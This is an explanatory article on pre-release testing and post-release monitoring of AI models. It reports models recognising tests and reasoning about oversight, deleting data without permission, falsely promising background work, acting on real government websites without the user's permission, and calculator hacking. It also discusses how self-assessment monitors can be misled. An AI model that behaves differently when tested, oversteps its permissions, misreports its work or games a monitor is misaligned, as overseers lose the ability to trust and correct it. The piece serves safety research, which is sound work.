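| Material | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
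|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The model classed 98.9% to 100% of the material in each conventional test as a test. It seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

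Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. On a scale from 0 to 100, a monitor rated the influence of reasoning about oversight at 50.5 in the scheming tests, 0.25 in the AIME mathematics problems and 0.05 in the replays. A model that suspects it is being tested has little reason to solve a mathematics problem differently, but its suspicion may make a test of honesty much less useful.

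These replays used GPT-5.2 with its own conversations, but before a real release, an older model will have written the earlier replies. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this matters and found that which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like other models judged it to be. Replacing up to nine of the last messages didn't remove the effect.

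Every model in Li and colleagues' experiment judged coding sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most realistic, so the cause seems to be style rather than simply the text coming from another company. They recommend using conversations from the same model family. OpenAI already does this, so the problem is probably worse for outsiders.

Results from newer models also indicate that the close match found with GPT-5.2 in ordinary chats doesn't extend to every model and task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replays of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The comparison isn't exact, because several models had produced the original sessions.

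Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in these replays and Sol received 73. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had shown awareness of being tested, Astra's lead was about the same. Awareness that appears in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

Another approach is to make invented tests more realistic. Simply telling a model that it is talking to real users does not work well. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models given this message still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested.

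Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays the user and the software. They had copies of the tested model suggest ways to make each step more convincing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated the invented scenario as more realistic than a real conversation in 26% of pairs, up from 10%. For GPT-5.5, the figure rose from 1% to 6%. Even when the scenarios began with the first message of a real coding session, the best result for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%.

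In the more realistic scenarios, Sonnet more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, while GPT-5.5 less often took drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. An unrealistic test can therefore overstate some risks and understate others.

Other developers have begun to compare their tests with real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows Williams and colleagues' method for measuring a model's awareness of being tested. On most safety tests, the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often as it did on prompts from real use. The exception was a test of attempts to get past its safety training, where the model sometimes pointed out the attempt, which may be useful.

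### Replaying work that uses tools

Coding agent sessions are harder to replay than chats because the agent changes things outside the conversation. A session may involve hundreds of tool calls, and giving an unreleased model the real tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only access to network services. They tried it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff.

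In the realism test, a judge model compared the real ending of a session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulation for the real session in 11.6% of pairs. With all four aids, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Later system cards report lower figures, 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used a newer judge model for these two, so the simulation may not have become worse.

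The original session helps the simulator most when the new model acts as the old one did. If the new model reads a file that the old one also read, the simulator can return the same text. If it does something the old one never did, the simulator has to generate more of the result itself. The test may therefore be least realistic when the new model's behaviour has changed the most.

The best evidence that these replays predict real behaviour comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the replays, it took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model. The replays were only partly a forecast, because some of the replayed sessions came from an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The match is also weaker evidence about customers, who use coding agents for different work and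 with different settings.

### Realistic data for outsiders

OpenAI can't give its users' private conversations to outside researchers, so nobody else can repeat the main study. WildChat, a public substitute, contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. Predictions based on these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the replays correctly predicted which of two models would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing.

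In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that tests using WildChat conversations also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to that in real use. But prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely linked to agents and tools than for the others. WildChat has few conversations involving agents or tools. In about two thirds of the sampled conversations, the user wrote no more than two messages, and 3% of the sample were just a single greeting.

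Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which makes it harder to tell a lie from a mistake. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonest and similar behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two methods gave almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.97. This is surprising, because Petri tests for serious misconduct in invented scenarios, while WildChat is mostly ordinary questions. Both methods may largely be measuring common faults, such as overconfidence. The judge may also favour models from its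 own company, and repeating the comparison with another OpenAI model as judge couldn't rule this out.

An outside group can use WildChat to forecast how a company's model will behave, but it needs the company's private data to check the forecast. It also needs access to the model before release, which developers give to only a few testers.

### What one replayed reply leaves out

Deployment simulation replaces one reply in a past conversation and then stops. In real use, the person answers, and the model's input then includes its own earlier replies. A model that flatters someone a little in each message might have a large effect after 50 messages, but the simulation would contain only one of its replies, after 49 from an older model.

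Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. Leaving this step out may therefore matter little for the average rates of these 20 behaviours, but it could still matter for the few people who have very long conversations.

Old conversations also can't show what people will do with new abilities. For example, conversations from before a chatbot could open an inbox don't show how people will ask it to manage their email. The four GPT-5 models were fairly similar, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for a model with very different tools or abilities.

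Tests can also leave out the software around the model. The bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning after an idle hour would have appeared in a replay only if the replay had reproduced the wait. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI notes that its forecasts cover the model without the other layers of protection, so it expected users to see fewer harmful answers than forecast. Sheahan and Carroll, by contrast, ran their comparison with all the safety software in place.

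OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The company still uses red-teaming and other targeted tests for rarer failures.

Developers could find more of the rare failures by replaying more of the conversations likely to cause them. Suppose 1% of conversations account for nearly all failures of a certain kind. A team could replay 100 times as many of those as a random sample would contain, then divide the number of failures by 100 to estimate the real rate. This works only if the team already knows which conversations are risky.

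## How are failures found and fixed after release?

OpenAI's forecasts before release were sometimes wrong by a large factor, and they couldn't cover the rarest failures. Developers therefore keep looking for problems after release. They have six main methods, listed roughly in order of use. The times are approximate and depend on how many people use the product.

| Method | What it can detect | How fast |
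|---|---|---|
| Release to a small share of users | Crashes and other frequent, obvious failures | Hours to days |
| Comparison with the old version | Changes in whatever the company measures | Days for common problems, months for rare ones |
| Test questions on the live system | Faults in servers, settings and software | About a day for a clear drop in quality |
| Review of conversations | Misbehaviour in real use, including unexpected kinds | Minutes to days after a conversation |
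| Rollback | Whether the new version caused the problem | Minutes for a prompt, about a day for a model |
| Tests built from incidents | The return of a known failure | Before the next release |

### Starting with a few users

In a staged release, a company gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users and raises the share in steps if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a large shop's assistant has 100,000 conversations a day and the new version mishandles one in 1,000. Suppose also that staff recognise the problem after three failures and then need two days to fix it.

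If every customer has the new version, it fails 100 times a day. Staff see three failures within an hour, but another 200 customers get bad answers before the fix. If only 1% of customers have it, three failures take about three days to appear, and two more follow before the fix. Staff find the problem more slowly with the smaller release, but about 5 customers are harmed instead of 203.

The company can also compare the two groups in an A/B test. If most users keep the old version, the number of conversations needed with the new one is roughly:

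*n* ≈ 8*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is how often the problem occurs and *d* is the change the company wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. If complaints rise from 2% to 3% of conversations, the shop needs about 2,000 conversations, or two days at 1% of traffic. If a rarer problem rises from 2 to 3 per 10,000, the shop needs about 200,000 conversations, which would take 200 days. Giving the new version to 10% of users would shorten that to about three weeks, but would expose ten times as many people to it.

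The comparison covers only what the company counts. The flattering GPT-4o update did well in its A/B test because users liked it.

### Test questions on the live system

Software can keep changing after a release reaches everyone, so some companies also send fixed test questions through the live product. Anthropic decided to do this after its 2025 routing bugs.

Suppose the shop asks 500 questions every hour and the assistant normally gets 80% right. After a day the shop has 12,000 answers, and chance variation in the average is about 0.4 percentage points. A fault that lowered accuracy by 3 points would be easy to see, but one that lowered it by 0.2 points would not, even if it ruined the answers for a few users.

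Test questions also have to take the same path through the software as customers' messages. A tester whose session stays on a working server won't notice that another server is broken.

### Reading what happened

Real conversations contain situations that nobody wrote a test for. Reading a random sample of them gives a fair estimate of how common a problem is, but it finds rare problems slowly. If one in 10,000 of the shop's conversations goes badly wrong and staff read 1,000 a day, they will find one about every ten days.

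Companies therefore use AI models to check far more conversations than people could and send suspicious ones to staff. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes how OpenAI does this with its employees' coding agents. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking examines the agents' tool use and written reasoning after each session. According to Blockchain News, it reviews more than 99.9% of traffic, within 30 minutes. The monitor caught every case that employees had reported, plus others they had not. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many cases both the employees and the monitor missed. The monitor also can't prevent the actions it finds, because it reviews each session only after it ends.

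A monitor also needs some idea of what to look for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a method from OpenAI that starts with users' reactions instead of a list of known faults:

1. A reasoning model reads past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow this, and looks for those in which the user's mood got worse.
2. It considers whether something ChatGPT did wrong may have caused the change, and quotes its evidence.
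3. AI models group the problems into common themes.

OpenAI uses this measure of users' mood only to choose which conversations to inspect more closely. Training ChatGPT to improve the measure would risk rewarding flattery again.

Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This makes violations only somewhat easier to find. If 1% of other conversations broke the rules, a reviewer would find about one violation in every 50 of these conversations instead of one in every 100, so most of the narrowing happens in the second step.

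Some problems were easy to recognise afterwards but hard to anticipate. One user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, to delete certain data. Without suggesting a backup, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows. Only the user's annoyed reply revealed the mistake. In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. In a third, it ended eight messages in a row by offering to do the next step instead of doing it, though none of those messages would look bad alone.

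Sheahan first checked the method's themes against known differences between models. They matched differences such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1's better instruction-following. The method can therefore recover real differences without a list of faults, although people had already noticed these ones. Sheahan also compared the AI judges with human experts on a test set with more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic. GPT-5 found more of the problems than o3, and o3 more than o1, with fewer mistakes overall. More capable judges also rated severity more accurately.

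The method depends on users being at least slightly unhappy. Sheahan reports that the judges found some faults that users seemed not to notice, but a user who enjoys a false compliment may give no sign the search can detect. The method can also miss harm to other people. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", the judges found one possible scam, a message asking someone for a gift card, only because the person requesting it seemed distressed.

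### A model that rates its own conversations

Anthropic's newest method checks every exchange, mainly for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how it has worked since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the software adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then records whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, how urgently a person should look at it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason. The user doesn't see this assessment, and it doesn't enter the context for the next reply.

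Having Claude assess a conversation takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed it. The server still holds the calculations in a temporary store, the KV cache, so it only has to process the added instruction and generate a short assessment. A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation again. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at under 2%. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers added 23%, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The later design, which uses probes, also adds little computation, but probes detect only the kinds of harm they were trained on.

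Self-assessment seems to generalise better. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, Claude still caught nearly as many cases of the removed kind. Among four models of different sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, with the same share of false alarms.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is an AI model following written instructions, so these figures measure agreement between two models, and harmful conversations that both miss don't lower the 78% or the 94%.

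Because most conversations are harmless, even a 1% false positive rate would overwhelm human reviewers. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation every night and sends staff the accounts with several serious flags in one day. If false flags were independent, a harmless customer with 100 conversations a day would get five or more on only about 0.3% of days. But they aren't fully independent, because a security company may trigger the same false alarm all day. For such a customer, Anthropic can add a note to the instruction, listing the work the customer has permission to do.

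凤凰网 reports that the method exposed a single API customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September it led staff to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. It has also revealed cases in which Claude acted without the user's permission.

It works much less well as a filter that blocks answers. In Anthropic's test, blocking reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers learned from each block which wording to change. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where attackers can't tell that anything has happened, but by then they already have the answer.

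O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out a deeper weakness. If a clever prompt has persuaded Claude that a request is legitimate, that prompt is still in the context when Claude assesses the conversation. A separate filter has less context but may not be misled by the same prompt. Claude also learned to make these assessments from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it may miss the same problems that model does. A future model that deceives users could also give a false assessment. These are good reasons to keep separate checks, as Anthropic does.

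### Going back, and building new tests

Once staff know that a new version is causing harm, the fastest way to stop the harm is often to restore the previous version. This works only if the company saved the whole earlier configuration, because the old weights with a new prompt may behave differently from either version.

When many things have changed, staff can find the cause by repeatedly halving the set of changes they need to search. Suppose the shop made 16 changes since the last good version. Staff restore the state after the eighth change and check whether the failure still occurs. The result shows which half to search next, and four such tests identify the change that triggered the failure. They may still have to look for an earlier change that the failure also depended on.

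A rollback doesn't recover refunds the assistant has already paid, remove false notes from customers' stored memories or delete a bad answer that someone posted online. It also removes the new version's improvements, which is why OpenAI chose not to return to an even earlier version when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o.

Developers can then turn the failure into a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first gave it to a limited number of staff and monitored its use. The model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not captured, so the company paused access and built new tests from those incidents. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the work throughout and can pause it.

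Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The replays were not exact copies, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It saw no serious safeguard failures in the first several weeks after access resumed. OpenAI also found that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, though it gives no figures.

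Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, objects to relying on this cycle, writing that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". The worry is that each repair removes the visible failures but leaves their cause, so the next failure may take a form that no existing test covers.

The way the developer uses the incidents can reduce this risk but not remove it. If the shop's assistant refuses a valid refund because of an outdated policy, a test that repeats the same conversation will soon become easy to pass. The shop could instead write 50 versions with other products, dates and wordings, use half to improve the assistant and test it on the rest. A good score on the second half would suggest that the repair covers that type of mistake, but it would be little evidence about other types.

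### Privacy, delay and what outsiders can see

Reviewing conversations requires storing them, at least for a while. Privacy controls slowed Anthropic's search for its 2025 routing bugs, and the company later required 30 days of storage for Fable 5. Some businesses refuse any storage, but a provider that stores nothing can't connect requests that look harmless individually but suspicious together.

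*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on a possible compromise between misuse detection and customer privacy. The system, which entered public testing in November, looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. This could help a bank find an employee who is misusing Claude. It would presumably be less useful when the company itself wants to misuse Claude, because the company would have less reason to cooperate.

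The other main problem is delay, which depends largely on how visible the failure is. Anyone could read Grok's antisemitic posts, and xAI switched the bot off about 16 hours after the update that caused them. Anthropic's first routing bug of 2025, which initially affected few requests, lasted a month. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that lasted eleven months. A missing filter produces no error message, and people who get normal answers have no reason to complain.

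Outsiders learned about that failure from a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a system card with each model. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), in which Anthropic said it also wanted to publish separate reports more often, covers cases where Claude acted improperly on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgment that the cases had minimal impact.

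Users depend most on a company's disclosures when the company reduces quality on purpose. After Anthropic disclosed its hidden limits on AI development work, Nathan Lambert called any model that silently becomes less capable "categorically misaligned", quoted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Users could object only because the system card mentioned the limits.

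### What NIST advises and the EU requires

NIST has described the problems of monitoring in detail but has set no rules for it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops that NIST staff held and 87 papers they reviewed. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether its service is consistent, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it follows the law, and its wider effects on people.

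Participants agreed that monitoring was necessary but lacked trusted standards for doing it. One said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". Others didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and participants thought that current efforts depended too much on which incidents reached the news. A model's developer also may not know how the shop is using its model, and the shop can't see what has changed inside the model. Both have competitive reasons to share little.

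The EU has binding rules, mainly for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Article 72, as summarised in Standard Intelligence's *Post-market monitoring*, requires providers of these systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. In the Act's original 2024 text, the deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 for some of the most widespread harms.

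An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that Articles 72 and 73 began to apply on August 2 to one group, AI in certain products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment also replaced some planned binding rules with guidance from the European Commission.

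The 2024 text of the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system that is changed in this way needs a new assessment. It is not obvious when a rewritten system prompt or a different retriever would qualify. IPEX, a document exchange for the EU's parliaments, lists guidance on this question as in preparation, along with guidance on monitoring and on reporting incidents.

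The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, whether or not anyone uses those models in a high-risk system. A shop's refund assistant is probably not high-risk, so under these monitoring rules the shop could change its prompt, filters or model without reporting the change to anyone.
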